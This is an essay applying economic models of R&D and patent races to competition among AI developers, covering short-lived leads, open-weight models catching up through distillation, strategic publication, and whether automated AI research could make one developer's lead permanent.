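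When leads are short, developers' main reason to spend is to stay close enough to the leader to keep their customers, because being ahead earns them less. A lead that brings in an extra $2 billion a year is worth about $270 million if it lasts seven weeks and $10 billion if it lasts five years.

A leader is less reluctant to replace its own product when that product will soon be out of date. Parra (2018) modelled an industry in which new patent holders repeatedly replace old ones. As a patent nears expiry, its owner has less profit to lose by replacing its own product. An AI developer whose best model will soon be outdated is in a similar position, which may help explain why OpenAI replaced its own models so often.

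### What it costs to catch up

In the simplest staged models, each firm has to pay for every stage itself, but AI developers can avoid part of that cost by learning from the leader. Epoch AI first estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep them private. It later estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening since October 2025.

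The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. It finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although the private tests may exaggerate the gap if the companies that ran open-weight models for the testers did so badly. The lag also varies by task. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

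Followers can match a leader's earlier model with less computing power. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training V4 Pro took about a seventh as much computing power as training GPT-5. The difference is large enough to matter, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and neither figure covers earlier research.

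Followers can save money through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This gives them examples of good work, so they don't have to discover how to produce it themselves. They can also read published research, study open-weight models and hire people who worked for the leader.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, compares leading and open models to the ends of a rubber band, because the open models keep getting pulled back towards the front. He expects the future of the race to depend on whether leading developers can stop others from copying their models cheaply. If they could, the four-month lag might become much longer, and the standard staged race models would fit better.

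A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers can approach that model's performance, but it usually needs its own research to surpass it. No open-weight model led Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and June 2026. The evidence therefore fits a race with two groups, in which a few developers with very large budgets compete for the lead and a larger number follow at lower cost.

The second group matters more to the first if customers don't need the best model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025. They think that by August 2026 the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. If customers agree, the prize for being four months ahead will shrink.

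Garicano and Saa-Requejo think it will, because a better model often does not remove the main obstacle to using AI. In their example, a tax authority looking for fraud can already find many suspicious returns with an existing model, but officials still have to justify each decision in law and deal with appeals. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect chip makers and the companies that put AI to work to collect most of the gains. They also note that EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, had to be rescued by 1980 because it had spent its earnings trying to stay ahead.

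In Aghion and colleagues' model, too much copying removes the reason to innovate. Developers' investment plans for 2026 kept growing while open-weight models were about four months behind, so copying had not yet discouraged the leaders. The leaders may have thought four months was long enough to earn back their investment, or they may have expected their lead to grow.

### Publishing to hold back a leader

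A follower may also publish its results on purpose. *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) studies this in a patent race. An inventor can patent only something that goes far enough beyond what is already public, so a follower that publishes its results raises this standard for both firms.

Suppose an invention must be three steps beyond public knowledge. The leader has taken two steps and the follower one, and each new step is equally likely to come from either firm. The leader needs one more step and the follower two, so the follower wins only if it takes the next two, a 25 percent chance. If the follower publishes its step, public knowledge advances by one step, so the leader needs two more and the follower three. The follower is still one step behind, but the longer race raises its chance of winning to 31 percent.

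Bar finds that firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Patient firms are more likely to publish, because publishing also delays the prize.

AI developers do not need a patent to sell a model, so a follower cannot hold back the leader in this way. But it can make winning less valuable by releasing a model that anyone can use, which gives customers a cheaper alternative and limits what the leader can charge. A company such as Meta, which earns its money elsewhere, loses the least by doing this. The leader can also learn from the release, so the gap in technology may not close.

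Leaders can also gain from disclosure. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that announces a pending patent application to influence what the follower sells and researches. An AI developer that publicises an unreleased model may likewise hope to convince rivals that they are too far behind to compete.

### Whether the race could end

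The evidence on market shares, short leads and copying fits a perpetual race. People who expect a single winner can accept this evidence and still argue that the race will end, because AI systems that automate AI research could make a small lead permanent.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system might find improvements that lead to a more capable system, which then finds further improvements. A developer could run many copies of the system at once, and they would work faster than people and without breaks.

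Suppose one developer is four months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles once a year on some measure, the leader is 26 percent more capable. If automated research made it double every month, the leader would be 16 times as capable. The rival would still reach each level only four months later, so faster progress alone would not make the lead permanent. The leader would have to use its advantage to keep the rival from catching up, for example by winning most of its customers or preventing it from copying new methods.

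Two obstacles could keep progress from speeding up this much. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers to design them. If the two contribute equally, ten times as much research labour with the same chips makes progress only about 3.2 times as fast. Companies may also find it hard to fit AI systems into their work, so a good test score does not guarantee a large gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for a rapid feedback loop limited, although they think at least some acceleration is plausible. They note that AI already writes code much faster than people do and in some cases predicts better than experts which research idea will work.

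If such a loop were already giving the leader a growing advantage, we would expect its rivals to fall further behind. On LM Arena, they came closer instead, at least until September 2026. The open-weight lag has widened slightly, which is weak evidence of a growing advantage, but other factors, such as a shortage of chips, could also explain it. Neither measure covers the models that developers use only internally, where a loop would appear first.

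The absence of a loop so far is also only weak evidence that one won't form later. Suppose AI systems do half the work of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes half as long. With AI doing 90 percent of the work, the project takes a tenth as long, and with 99 percent, a hundredth. Most of the speedup comes when the last part of the work is automated, so a developer could automate much of its research before it gained a large advantage over its rivals.

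Even Garicano and Saa-Requejo allow for this possibility. Google beat Microsoft in internet search partly because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. They say a similar process might work in coding, and describe AI that improves itself as the extreme case. They doubt the process would work as well in industries such as machine-tool manufacturing, where customers keep control of the data a developer would need.

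The possibility of a permanent lead can drive a developer's investment even if the developer is not confident that the race will end. Suppose a developer thinks that getting ahead this year would bring in $2 billion of ordinary profit and raise its chance of winning a permanent lead worth $1 trillion by one percentage point. That increase is worth $10 billion in expectation, five times the ordinary profit. Evidence that customers currently divide their spending among several developers would not change this calculation much. It would change much only if the developer had reason to think that a permanent lead was impossible or worth far less.

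This belief also makes it harder for developers to hold back, because the threat of retaliation does less to deter a sprint that could win a permanent lead. The waiting period that Amodei proposed would slow the loop and give rivals time to catch up before the next round.

### What rivals can see and what they want

Most staged models assume that each firm knows its rivals' positions. Public ratings come close to providing this information for released AI models. Raman and colleagues point out that the ratings also give developers a common target, which may lead them to improve the same things.

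Developers know much less about their rivals' research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record how they divide their computing power, how much they rely on AI for important decisions and how their researchers spend their time. They expect companies to share some of this only with auditors or governments, because it is commercially sensitive. A developer that had automated more of its research than its rivals could therefore build a lead before they noticed. Models with a detection lag describe this better than models in which firms see everything.

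Many models also assume that the prize is worth the same to every firm, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want different things from AI. Cohen and colleagues put Google's advertising revenue at more than $260 billion a year, while their figures imply that users of the Gemini app pay it only about $40 million. If Gemini prevented the loss of 1 percent of the advertising revenue, it would protect $2.6 billion, more than 60 times what the app's users pay. Google therefore has reason to stay in the race even if it never makes much money from its assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business to protect and need to make money from AI itself.

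A developer that values the prize more may outlast one that is closer to winning, as in Harris and Vickers's model, so comparing developers' technology may be a poor way to predict which will drop out.

Governments may value the prize differently from private investors. Späth argues that for the United States and China, AI is a race in which coming first is decisive, because the best models and the most computing power bring military and economic dominance. Other countries can get most of what they need from models that are slightly behind. A government that shares his view might support a developer after private investors had stopped funding it, so the race could last longer than commercial profits would justify.

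### The models that fit best

Each row of the table covers one condition. The evidence on some conditions may change quickly, especially if developers automate more of their research.

| Condition in the simplest models | Evidence so far | Models that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| One firm takes the whole prize | Several developers earn large revenues, and many customers can switch | Contests in which firms spend to win a share of the market |
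| A lead lasts | The median leading model stays on top for about seven weeks, but OpenAI led for most of ten months | Perpetual races with a changing lead |
| Each firm pays the full cost of every stage | Open-weight models are about four months behind and can cost much less to train | Races with spillovers |
| The race has a definite end | No developer had pulled permanently ahead by September 2026, but automated research could make that possible | Perpetual races; patent races and preemption if a lead could become permanent |
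| Firms see each other's progress | Rivals can test released models but not those in internal use | Races with a detection lag |
| The prize is worth the same to everyone | Google is protecting its advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic need revenue from AI | Races and contests with unequal prizes |
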